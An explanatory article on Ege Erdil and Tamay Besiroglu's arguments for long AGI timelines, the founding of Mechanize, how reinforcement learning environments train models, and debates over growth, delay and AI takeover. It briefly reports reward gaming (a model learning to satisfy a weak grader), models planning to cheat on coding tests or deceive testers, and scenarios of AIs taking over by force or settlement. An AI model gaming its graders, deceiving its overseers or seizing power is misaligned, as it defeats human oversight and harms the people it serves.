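# Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on long AGI timelines and the founding of Mechanize

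## Epoch AI, Mechanize and the April 2025 podcast

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are AI forecasters who founded Mechanize with their colleague Matthew Barnett in April 2025. The San Francisco company aims to automate all paid work. That month, in an interview of about three hours on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which has many listeners in the AI industry, Erdil and Besiroglu argued that AI able to do every remote job was roughly twenty years away. This was a long timeline by the industry's standards, though they had started Mechanize to help bring such AI about sooner. They also expected the world economy to grow by 30% a year or more once it arrived.

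Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, made this loose target concrete by asking when to expect a drop-in remote worker, an AI system that can do everything a person working remotely by computer can do, without anyone redesigning the job around it. Erdil said around 2045, and Besiroglu said about five years sooner. People in the field distinguish capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able, from alignment work, which aims to give them the goals and conduct that their makers or users intend. Mechanize does capabilities work, so its launch angered many people who had regarded the founders' previous employer, Epoch AI, as an ally in making AI safe.

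### From a forecasting site to Epoch AI

Besiroglu and Erdil met on the chat server of Metaculus, a website where members put probabilities on future events. Besiroglu was then a graduate student doing economics research at Cambridge, and Erdil was an undergraduate in computer science in Ankara. Besiroglu told Patel that Erdil nonetheless knew more about economic growth and economic history than almost any of his Cambridge peers, and the two began to work together. The jobs site Welcome to the Jungle lists the third founder, Barnett, as a former data scientist at Metaculus and Besiroglu as its former lead for strategy and operations.

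Besiroglu then did research at MIT, which he disliked. He said the bureaucracy made it hard to hire people or expand projects, and that the head of his group had little interest in work that journals would not value. He was already collaborating with another researcher, Jaime Sevilla, and the two launched Epoch AI in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. They later hired Erdil. Besiroglu said he was motivated by frustration with the quality of online argument about AI's future, and that this still motivated him.

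Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute. Its staff collect data on how developers build AI models, especially on training compute (the total amount of calculation used to train a model), and make benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. They use this material to make forecasts, such as how much larger training runs can grow before electricity or chip production runs short. The institute's stated aim, as quoted by Dyos (2025) in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, is to "scrutinize the driving forces behind AI" and forecast its effects on the economy and society. Forecasters with much shorter timelines (predictions of when a given level of AI will arrive) use the same data. Sevilla has said that two of the best-known arguments for AGI within a few years, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with both.

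Outsiders disagree about what kind of organisation Epoch was. Dyos calls it an industry watchdog, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *You Better Mechanize*, calls it an AI safety organisation. Readers who accepted Mowshowitz's label had more reason to feel let down when three of Epoch's researchers founded Mechanize.

### The announcement and the interview

On 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said in *Announcing Mechanize Inc* that they would build "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" for automating the whole economy. Barnett had already left Epoch by then, but Besiroglu and Erdil would stay for another month or so, according to a post by Erdil that Dyos cites.

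Most of the short announcement explains why existing AI models could not yet do people's jobs. The founders said the models were unreliable and coped badly with long contexts (large amounts of material to keep in mind at once). They said the models also struggled with agency (acting on their own towards a goal) and multimodality (handling images, sound and text together), and could not carry out a long plan without drifting off it. The founders noted that real jobs require these abilities. An employee works for weeks on tasks with no clear test of success, coordinates with colleagues, and changes priorities when interrupted.

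The founders of Mechanize also expected most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary labour, rather than from the mass of brilliant researchers suggested by "country of geniuses in a datacenter", an image popularised by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They measured the potential market by total wages, which they put at around $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. Those figures are better read as a ceiling than as a market estimate, because employers would presumably pay much less than current wages if software could do the same work cheaply.

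The investors named in the original announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, were Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub; Daniel Gross, his investing partner; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist; Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic; Marcus Abramovitch; and Dwarkesh Patel. The version on Mechanize's website in 2026 omits Dean without explanation, though the company's *Software Engineer* job advertisement still lists him.

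In the episode notes, Patel disclosed his stake. Erdil had also tutored him in history for a series of interviews about twentieth-century Asia. Despite these ties, Patel spent much of the first hour pressing his guests for earlier AGI dates. He had recently interviewed the blogger Scott Alexander and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo about a much shorter timeline. *AI 2027*, which they co-wrote with others, argued for AGI around 2027, and Patel presented the new episode as a totally different scenario. The opening chapter in his notes is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", although Erdil's estimate of 2045 was two decades away.

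### How a reinforcement learning environment trains a model

Mechanize builds reinforcement learning environments and sells them to companies that train AI models, but does not train models itself. An environment is a simulated task or workplace, with automatic scoring, in which a model learns by trial and error. A page for prospective engineers on the company's site, *What working at Mechanize is like*, compares a single task to a take-home test for a job applicant. Each task has a prompt with instructions, a workspace in which the model carries them out, and a grader that scores the result as a number.

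For example, a model doing an accounts clerk's task might be told that one of last month's suppliers charged more than the agreed price, and instructed to find the invoice and ask for a corrected one. Its workspace has a simulated inbox with a few hundred messages, a folder of purchase orders, and a chat channel where a simulated colleague answers questions. The model takes one action at a time, such as opening a message, until it has sent its email or run out of time. The grader then inspects the outcome. The attempt scores 1 if the model emailed the right supplier, named the right invoice and sum, and left the other suppliers alone. Otherwise it scores 0.

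The AI company runs the same task many times. Because the model picks its actions partly at random, the attempts differ. Suppose that two attempts out of eight succeed, so that the average score is 0.25. One common method then compares each attempt's score *r* with the average *r̄*:

*A = r − r̄*

Each success gets *A* = 0.75 and each failure *A* = −0.25. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, to make the actions in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, in proportion to *A*. If the successful attempts all included checking the purchase order before writing, the model becomes more likely to check purchase orders. This method requires only an automatic way to recognise a good result, so nobody has to write out the correct steps.

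The arithmetic also explains why the AI companies need so many tasks. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A task therefore stops being useful once training has taught the model to do it every time. The technical blogger jxzhangjhu points out in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* that a typical benchmark for AI agents contains a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

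Writing good graders is slow, skilled work because training pushes the model towards whatever earns the score, even if the designer intended something else. If a grader checked only whether an email had been sent, the model would learn to send any email. Designers therefore have to foresee a wide range of odd behaviour, as Dataconomy notes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build their own environments, but there is enough work for outside specialists too. Mechanize, one of these specialists, chose to make a few very realistic environments rather than many simple ones.

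Demand has grown because the AI companies have changed how they improve their models. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis from January 2026, Kourabi and Dylan Patel attribute the major recent gains in capability to more reinforcement learning and describe the labs as intent on scaling it further. Mechanize's founders had predicted this, and they had an obvious interest in doing so.

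### From simulated offices to coding, and then to Google

In the announcement, Mechanize promised to simulate "the full scope of what people do at their jobs", but within days Besiroglu said it would begin with white-collar work, because manual labour would need robots. On 30 May 2025 Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu published *How to fully automate software engineering*. They argued that a lack of realistic environments would soon hold back reinforcement learning, and said their immediate goal was to remove this obstacle. They did not expect programmers to disappear when AI wrote most of the code, since compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already produce nearly all machine code and software engineers still have jobs.

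Software was a practical place to start because programs can be run and tested, which makes them much easier to score by machine than a tactful email to a supplier.

In June 2025 the founders gave an interview to the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, they described simulated inboxes, web browsers, code editors and Slack, the chat program, and Besiroglu compared the work to "creating a very boring video game". They also disagreed publicly about how long full automation of computer work would take, with Barnett saying 10 to 20 years and Besiroglu and Erdil saying 20 to 30. Besiroglu's estimate is hard to reconcile with the podcast two months earlier, where his date worked out to about 2040.

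Mechanize says it sells to "the leading AI labs". It does not name them, and its site gives no revenue figures. In April 2026 the company announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, so it sold less than 2% of itself. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists the new investors as Marco Mascorro, Devendra Chaplot and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. In May Mechanize released GBA Eval, a benchmark that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write from scratch a program that runs games for the Game Boy Advance, a Nintendo handheld console, on an ordinary computer. According to the Chinese portal Ifeng's *Google reportedly poaching an AI coding team* (2026), Mechanize says it made the benchmark because existing public tests sometimes overstate and sometimes understate how well models program.

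In early August 2026 Business Insider reported, citing four people familiar with the talks, that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, three times the company's April valuation. According to Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, Google would hire some of the roughly 35 employees to help evaluate and develop its models, and would take a non-exclusive licence to the technology. Mechanize would continue to exist and keep ownership of what it had built. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) attributes the proposed deal to Google's weakness in coding, where many customers preferred Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents.

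The deal went through by 12 September, according to Sina's *Google completes its talent acquisition of the startup Mechanize* (2026), which relays a further Business Insider report. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists him at Google DeepMind from August, and a news item on the jobs site Simplify describes him as a research scientist there and Mechanize's former chief executive. The final price is not known, since the $1.5 billion figure comes from people describing talks that were still under way. It is also unclear who now runs Mechanize, or what Erdil and Barnett are doing. At the time of the talks, the company still said its long-term goal was to automate all valuable work, but the products it had released by then were for training and testing AI programmers.

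## Why they expect full automation of remote work only around 2045

Erdil's date of around 2045 was for AI that can do "literally everything" people can do remotely. Besiroglu told Patel to move it earlier by five years or 20%. Assuming a twenty-year wait, that gives 2040 or 2041.

To estimate the date, Erdil and Besiroglu counted the abilities AI had gained and the ones it still lacked. Erdil did not extend a trend line because he thinks no trend leads to full automation. AI had automated so little of the economy that extrapolating from that share would give a wait of centuries, which he also rejected.

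### Counting the missing abilities

Besiroglu said that developers had increased training compute by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about ten years. Over that time he counted roughly three big new abilities in AI: playing complex games such as Go, then using language well, and then reasoning, writing code and doing some mathematics. That is about one new ability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of compute.

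He then suggested that AI might still lack agency, full multimodality and coherence over very long tasks, much the same weaknesses that Mechanize's announcement listed. But he estimated that energy and chip supply would let compute grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories took a sizeable share of world output.

If exactly those three abilities are missing and one arrives every three years, the last arrives in 2034. But if each requires three more orders of magnitude of compute, the three together require nine, and the world can afford only three or four, enough for one ability. At the old pace of about one order a year, developers would use up four by 2029, and the other five would have to come from better chips. Besiroglu equated Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, with growth of about 30% a year. At that rate, a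 100,000-fold improvement takes 44 years, so the last ability would arrive in 2073.

So the same premises give 2034 if new abilities arrive at a steady rate over time, or 2073 if they arrive in step with growth in compute. Getting to 2045 takes a further assumption, such as seven missing abilities at three years each, or better algorithms that make up for much of the missing compute. The argument is a decent reason to doubt that AGI will arrive in 2027, but a weak reason to expect it in any particular later year.

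Mowshowitz objected that developers were getting more out of each unit of compute, and that AI was already speeding up their work. Besiroglu lent this objection some support in the interview when he guessed that running a model as able as the original GPT-4 had become about a hundred times cheaper. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, replies that software efficiency does not improve everything equally. In his view, developers need large experiments to discover the important improvements, many of which are useless in small models. If so, algorithmic progress would slow when growth in compute slows.

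Patel suspected that the remaining steps were small. Teaching models to reason had taken perhaps 1% more compute, so teaching them to do long stretches of computer work might take as little. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looks like a small step only in hindsight. To build a reasoning model in 2015, a developer would first have had to gather tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) and train a model on tens of thousands of chips. He expected autonomy to look simple in hindsight too, perhaps three to five years later. Mowshowitz thinks this example counts against Besiroglu, since a problem that looked insurmountable in 2015 was solved within a decade.

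### The revenue and brain-compute estimates

Erdil's essay, published nine days after Mechanize's announcement, gives better grounds for expecting full automation to take about twenty years. He estimates that people whose jobs could be done remotely earn roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asks when AI revenue might reach that level. He uses the revenue of NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips for AI, as a proxy. That revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its average rate, but would take centuries if it kept adding $20 billion of annual revenue every quarter, as it had since early 2023.

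Erdil chose a path between these, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. The fast path needs about seven doublings at a year each. With Erdil's slowdown, each doubling takes about 1.43 times as long as the one before, so the seven take roughly 26 years. His evidence for a slowdown is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then, after inflation, at most twice more in the next 25 years. He still gave full automation within ten years a 30% chance.

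Erdil's other estimate compares chips with brains. He expects AI to need at least as much computation as the people it replaces, and he puts a brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or roughly 10²⁵ for all of humanity. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy 10²⁶ operations per second in twenty years, ten times the human total. This points to 2045, but the calculation counts everyone's brain, and most people do not work remotely. By Erdil's own reasoning, AI would need to match only the brains of remote workers, so the same calculation could support an earlier date.

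### Travel agents, chess players and mathematicians

These numbers reflect a belief that jobs are more complicated than they look, and that automating one task leaves most of the job for people to do. In the podcast, Erdil said that AI could not yet book a flight properly, but that this hardly mattered because booking flights is a small part of what travel agents do.

Mowshowitz asked o3, an OpenAI model, to divide a travel agent's work into six parts, including finding out what the client wants, handling payments, dealing with cancellations and negotiating with hotels. He judged that AI could already do some of these or soon would, and that only negotiation gave people a lasting advantage. He also argued that AI's skills at such tasks improve together, so an AI that can do several parts will soon be able to do the rest. Workers can lose out even if a job doesn't vanish completely, because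 if AI does 90% of the work, one person can do what remains of ten people's jobs.

Evidence from April 2026 favours Erdil here. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, although it was already very good at many of the individual skills involved.

Besiroglu and Erdil explain the gap with Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI tends to master what people find hard, such as chess, sooner than what they find easy, such as picking up a cup. Besiroglu attributes this pattern to evolution. Natural selection worked on movement and perception for hundreds of millions of years, so people are superb at them without noticing. Language is perhaps 100,000 years old and chess much younger, so evolution had little time to improve people at either, which makes human performance easier for a machine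 to beat.

In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a debate recorded while both men worked at Epoch, Erdil and Barnett suggested judging whether evolution optimised a skill by how much people vary at it. Computers needed about five orders of magnitude more compute, as well as better software, to go from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. Since people's brains differ little in size, a gap that wide among them suggests that evolution never optimised the skill. Nearly everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture, however, and Barnett took that narrow spread as a sign that evolution had optimised that skill.

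It is less clear whether office work depends on skills that are easy or hard for AI. Patel pointed out that animals cannot book flights or carry out long plans in unfamiliar places, which would make planning a recent skill and so easy for AI. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that people pulled ahead mainly because language and culture let them learn from each other. Mowshowitz found this absurd, and added that if culture was the decisive advantage, AIs already have it, since they can absorb everything people have written.

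Erdil also thought that models relied on knowledge where a person would have to be creative. Although they had more knowledge than any human, he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept even "slightly interesting to a human mathematician", and even a small idea fit for a Sunday magazine would have counted. Patel pointed out that reasoning models had existed for only six months, but Besiroglu thought that was long enough, given how much mathematics they had produced.

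### The METR trend

Patel's best evidence for earlier dates came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. They call this length the model's time horizon. It had been doubling every seven months, and Patel noted that at this pace models would do tasks that take people a month or a year by 2030.

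Erdil objected to METR's tasks, which had to be compact and self-contained so that they could be scored automatically. One task was to repair a model whose internal numbers someone had scrambled. A person who can do that is probably a good researcher, but an AI that can do it may lack many of an ordinary colleague's abilities, including coping with vague instructions and a huge codebase.

The trend has since sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, though the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon in November at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued,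 the horizon would reach a full working year in the summer of 2028.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Models therefore moved through that range quickly, which explains some of the earlier progress. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so the same effect cannot explain the jump from five hours to a week.

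Erdil's criticism of the tasks has held up better than his scepticism about the pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that require judgment. In one exercise, models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

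### Would automated researchers shorten the wait?

AI might only have to learn AI research, rather than every job, before progress took off. Each improvement would make AI better at research, which would lead to further improvements, all on roughly the same stock of chips. People in the field call this a software-only singularity, and most forecasts of AGI within a few years depend on it.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt it for two reasons. They think research takes many more skills than coding tests measure, especially a sense of which directions are worth pursuing. They also think researchers need compute for experiments, so a million AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend much of their time waiting. Besiroglu noted that major advances tend to come from labs with plenty of chips, and that many of these advances, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models),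 were ways to use more compute. Patel countered that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less compute. Erdil saw no contradiction, because a lab needs both good management and enough chips.

The dispute turns on how well extra thinking can replace missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when one input is a poor replacement for another. Let *R* be the amount of research effort and *C* the compute, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, output is

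*Y = 2RC / (R + C)*

If the number of researchers grows 1,000-fold and compute stays fixed, output rises to 2,000/1,001, or about 2. Adding more researchers can never raise it above 2. If output is instead the square root of the product *RC*, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1, the same increase in researchers multiplies output by about 32. An intelligence explosion is hard to get from the first formula and much easier from the second.

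Patel cited a survey by Kokotajlo in which AI researchers said that with a thirtieth of their compute they would make about a third of their usual progress. With equal weights on compute and researchers, the formulas predict less progress, about a fifteenth at an elasticity of 0.5 and a little under a fifth at an elasticity of 1, so these researchers evidently think compute matters less than equal weights imply. Their answer fits either elasticity if the weights are adjusted, but a thousandfold increase in researchers then multiplies output by about 14 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 100 at an elasticity of 1. Erdil added that one researcher with few chips still benefits from discoveries made by others with many, so the survey is weak evidence about a whole industry short of compute.

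Neither side had the experimental evidence it needed. Besiroglu said that some labs give different teams different amounts of compute and staff, but that nobody had published the results. He also conceded that if AGI arrived in 2027, a software-only singularity would be quite likely. There would have been little time to add chips, so most of the progress must have come from better software.

In the podcast, Erdil doubted that AI had sped up research much. That is harder to maintain after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further,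 according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and because the company keeps adding chips, its speed-up cannot show what would happen if chips ran short.

### The tests they set

Erdil and Besiroglu named several things that AI could not yet do, and said which of them would change their minds.

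Erdil expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025. Mowshowitz said he had already seen OpenAI's Operator do it that April; but AI took longer to do it reliably. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from early 2026, says reasoning models had improved greatly at mathematics and coding but could not simply book a flight, and that newer agents might be changing this. Erdil had never treated booking a flight as an important test, so it is weak evidence about the 2045 forecast.

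Besiroglu set a harder test, saying it would be a "substantial update" if an AI finished an arbitrary new game from Steam, the online game shop, with no tutorials in its training data. In April 2025 Erdil said AI was "very far" from passing it, while Mowshowitz thought AI was not far from finishing an unseen turn-based game, though real-time games might take a bit longer. Erdil now expects AI to beat any game on Steam in 2027.

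Besiroglu gave OpenAI about a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion a year in revenue and said that only something like $500 billion would change his view much. In the debate with Barnett, Erdil expected OpenAI to take in about $12 billion in 2025, roughly triple its 2024 revenue, and he no longer found the company's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 implausible. In 2023 he had guessed that leading labs might take ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion.

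Besiroglu had also said that models were poor at choosing which problems to work on. METR's exercise in designing tests suggests that this was still true in November 2026.

### How Erdil's date has moved

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023, Erdil expected that AI would be able to do 99% of remote jobs in 40 years. Ajeya Cotra estimated 13 years and Kokotajlo 4. By the time of the debate with Barnett, Erdil had shortened his estimate to about 30 years, and he admitted that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in both mathematics and revenue. Barnett asked whether someone who keeps revising in the same direction should "update all the way". Erdil replied that he had not revised often enough to suspect a bias.

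Erdil has since moved his date closer twice more, to about 2045 in April 2025 and to 2040 in November 2026, when he was a researcher at Google DeepMind. He gave the latest date in a conversation with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026). His expected date has moved more than two decades closer in three years. Kokotajlo's answer from 2023 pointed to late 2027, and he still thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research that year. Besiroglu has been less consistent, and FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* names him as an exception to the general shift towards earlier dates between 2023 and 2025.

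Patel has moved much further than either guest. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says he expects superintelligence by 2030.

Erdil has also become less dismissive of the software-only singularity. In his 2025 essay he gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. In November 2026 he put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10 to 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and the two agreed that the difference was not huge.

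## The case for automating work as fast as possible, and the objections

Late in the interview, Patel asked why anyone should hurry a change that many people consider dangerous. The founders' answer, there and in later essays, has four premises: that broad automation would bring explosive growth (about 30% a year or more), that each year of delay leads to an enormous number of deaths, that pausing AI development would not make it safer, and that AIs are unlikely to take over. Growth is a reason to hurry only if hurrying adds little danger, so much of the case depends on the last two premises.

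### Growth from manufactured workers

Erdil thinks economies grow slowly today because people are the bottleneck. Machines replace them poorly, and their number rises slowly. He put the elasticity of output at about 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital, which corresponds roughly to

*Y = A × L⁰·⁶ × K⁰·³*

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *A* is the level of technology. Ten times as much capital only doubles output, and ten times as much labour quadruples it. Ten times as much of both gives nearly eight times the output. With human-level AI, companies could manufacture labour as they now manufacture machines, so both could grow together. If each grew by 30% a year, output would grow by about 27% a year before any improvement in technology. Erdil suggested China around 2000 as a rough picture of such growth, though a slower one, because China added capital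 without a comparable increase in workers.

Besiroglu supported the forecast with a calculation about a single chip. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, cost about $30,000 and performed very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, the founders' estimate for a human brain. If it could run software as capable as a person, it might earn an American wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year. It would earn back its price in four to seven months, and its owner could buy another. Besiroglu took this to imply a doubling time of about a year. Growth of 30% a year requires doubling only every 2.6 years, so his estimate left some room for error.

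The calculation leaves out a lot. Electricity matters little, since a 700-watt chip running all year uses about $600 worth at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The estimate of the brain's computing power matters far more. If human-level work took ten chips instead of one, they would take three to six years to earn back their price. Competition among the new AI workers would also push pay below $50,000, while demand would push up the price of chips. And the calculation covers only how fast a fleet of chips could double, but an economy also needs factories, power stations and equipment. It is a good argument that human-level AI would attract enormous investment, but a poor estimate of how fast the whole economy would grow.

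Patel raised the economist Tyler Cowen's objection about cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending and so hold back overall growth. Besiroglu accepted the effect but said it was qualitative and predicts no particular growth rate without further assumptions. Erdil wanted objectors to state which tasks resist automation, how much of the economy they make up, and how poorly other things substitute for them. He added that people who lose their jobs can move to the work that remains. If AI takes over half of all work and the other half alone limits output, moving everyone into that half doubles output, but only once, and growth of 30% a year would use up the gain in under three years. If AI takes over 90%, the gain is tenfold and lasts almost nine years. The founders' argument therefore depends on nearly complete automation, including of the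 physical work they expect to be automated late.

Other economists had asked Erdil and Besiroglu how much better a haircut or a restaurant meal could get. Erdil replied that this is an objection to a level of output, not to a rate of growth. An economy takes 78 years to grow tenfold at 3% a year and nine years at 30%, and economists rarely call the slower growth impossible. Mowshowitz thought this was a great point, but found it strange that the two men spent an hour on AI's limits and then forecast 30% growth. The two positions are compatible if bottlenecks limit growth mainly when one input increases without the others. But Erdil's reply does not address steps that take a fixed time, such as testing a drug.

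Erdil considered regulation the best objection to explosive growth. The world has refrained from cloning people, and he thought it not unreasonable to give a 10 to 20% chance that global coordination would slow AI enough to prevent explosive growth. He expected rivalry between countries to defeat most such efforts, and thought one large permissive country might be enough to defeat them. Besiroglu suggested that other countries might then copy the norms of somewhere like the United Arab Emirates, which might not be liberal, though neither man counted this as a drawback.

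They admit that wages will eventually fall. At first AI does part of a job and the worker earns more for the rest, but later AIs compete for all of it. Erdil expected people to own enormous amounts of capital by then, and Besiroglu mentioned houses and retirement accounts, though many people have neither. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Barnett listed other sources of income: welfare, charity, relatives, and jobs such as childcare where customers may prefer a person. A commenter replied that people whose labour nobody needs also lose the bargaining power to secure these things. Mowshowitz doubted that people would even keep their capital, because property rights have never been secure in the long run.

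Past growth has reached people unevenly. A forum commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a later essay by the founders, used the World Inequality Database to compare wealth in 1820 and 2024. By his reading, which he asked others to check, the richest 1% of Americans became about 23 times wealthier, while the average wealth of the poorest fifth of Indians rose from $58 to $228.

### What a year's delay costs

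Erdil guessed that each year of delay might cause 100 million people now alive to die, or perhaps 150 or 200 million. He multiplied 100 million by $10 million, a high estimate of the value of one life. That makes $1,000 trillion, about nine times what the world produces in a year.

The United Nations estimates that about 62 million people die each year. That number will rise as the world's population ages, but Erdil's sum should include all of these deaths only if AI starts preventing every death as soon as the technology arrives. The $10 million figure comes from rich countries, and most people die elsewhere. Besiroglu instead estimated how much consumption people would give up to have automation a year sooner, and got tens of trillions of dollars, a small fraction of Erdil's total.

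Patel objected that a year matters little beside the whole future if haste makes disaster more likely. Erdil answered that to oppose speeding up, a person must first care a great deal about the long-run future and believe that present actions can influence it. The first part is wrong, even on his own numbers. Suppose that only the 8.2 billion people now alive count. If a year's delay costs 62 million lives, it saves more lives than it costs when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

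*62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76%*

that is, by about three-quarters of a percentage point. With Erdil's 100 million deaths the threshold is 1.2 points, and with 200 million it is 2.4. If AI prevented only half of all deaths in its first year, the UN's figure would give a threshold of about 0.4.

Someone who expects a year of careful work to lower the risk by two percentage points should therefore favour the delay on all but Erdil's highest figures, even if they give no weight to future generations. Barnett thinks AIs are unlikely to take power by force and that a pause would hardly change the odds. His view is consistent with this calculation, but his conclusion depends on whether delay reduces the risk.

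### Pausing AI and steering the future

Erdil doubted that slowing down would help alignment research, because he thought researchers need large models to study. He said that if they had worked with the computing budgets of 2016, they would have found none of the things that later proved useful, and that a pause today would leave them similarly stuck in ten years. He and Besiroglu thought it was unclear whether speed makes disaster more or less likely, and that if it makes no difference, people may as well have the benefits sooner.

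The 2016 example is a good argument against stopping at one scale indefinitely, but a much weaker one against slowing down. If researchers had two years with each generation of models instead of one, they would still get to study the bigger models and would have more time to find each one's faults. Even during a complete pause, they could study models that can write programs and deceive their testers, which nobody had in 2016.

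The founders also doubt that people can steer the distant future on purpose. Patel offered the British campaign against slavery as a counterexample. Erdil thought slavery ended mainly because industrialisation made it inefficient, and noted that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel replied that in Rome a more developed economy had meant more slavery.

Erdil warned against relying on detailed plans, citing the British government's forecast of hundreds of thousands of air-raid casualties in the first weeks of the Second World War. By his account, six years of war produced fewer. He would rather see better institutions that can adapt as events unfold than detailed plans for AI made now. Patel pointed out that influencing the arrival of AI is far easier than influencing events a thousand years away. Erdil agreed that people now have much more leverage than people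 had 2,000 years ago, but thought their leverage was still small.

This uncertainty should trouble the founders too. By their own forecast, the cures and wealth they used to justify Mechanize were about twenty years away, yet they were confident enough in those benefits to start a company.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, October 2025) went further and argued that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of technology. As evidence, it cites inventions that several people made independently, such as the modern method of smelting aluminium, which an American and a Frenchman both discovered in 1886. It also cites the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had both developed irrigation, street grids and tax bureaucracies after more than 10,000 years apart. Countries can give up nuclear power because coal and gas can replace it, but nuclear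 weapons have no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. The founders expect AI that replaces workers to spread as nuclear weapons did, since any country without it would fall behind. In their view, attempts to block such technologies "will only delay the inevitable".

Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that societies can still choose to develop some technologies before others. A commenter in Kulveit's thread argued that people have some control over even the most decisive weapons, because nuclear arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War and countries have refrained from using them. The same commenter compared AI to a car that must stop eventually, and said its passengers would still rather brake than hit a wall. The founders concede in their essay that delay is possible, which is what supporters of a pause want. Even if the outcome is fixed, people can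 still choose how fast to reach it, and the cost-of-delay calculation assumes that this choice matters enormously.

### Whether AIs would take over

Erdil agreed that AIs will eventually do most of the economy's work and could probably take over if they coordinated, but he doubted they would want to. The United States could invade Guatemala, he said, but it would gain little. AIs would begin as a small part of the workforce and expand their role within existing laws and markets, and undermining those would harm them too. Once they earned nearly all the world's income, seizing the rest would add little. Besiroglu said that differing values do not cause war by themselves. Research on conflict suggests that other conditions are also needed, such as misjudging an opponent's strength or refusing to bargain over something sacred. Without these, both sides do better by settling.

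Patel answered that the Spanish relied on local labour in the Americas, and the East India Company could have gone on trading with India's rulers, but both conquered anyway. The conquerors didn't have to be united, either. Cortés broke off his campaign to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and the Aztecs still lost. AIs that are copies of one another might coordinate much better. Patel also noted that a peaceful settlement can amount to a takeover if people see that they are outmatched and accept whatever the AIs offer. Besiroglu found a peaceful transfer much less worrying, since people might end up far richer. Mowshowitz asked why AIs that had nearly everything would leave the rest alone, or maintain the public goods that people need to survive.

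Erdil thought the best argument against takeover was probably how existing models behave. People expect AIs to become misaligned as they grow more intelligent, he said, but "I just don't see the evidence for that." Patel mentioned OpenAI research in which models planned to cheat on coding problems, and Erdil compared them to pupils given a test with the answers on the back.

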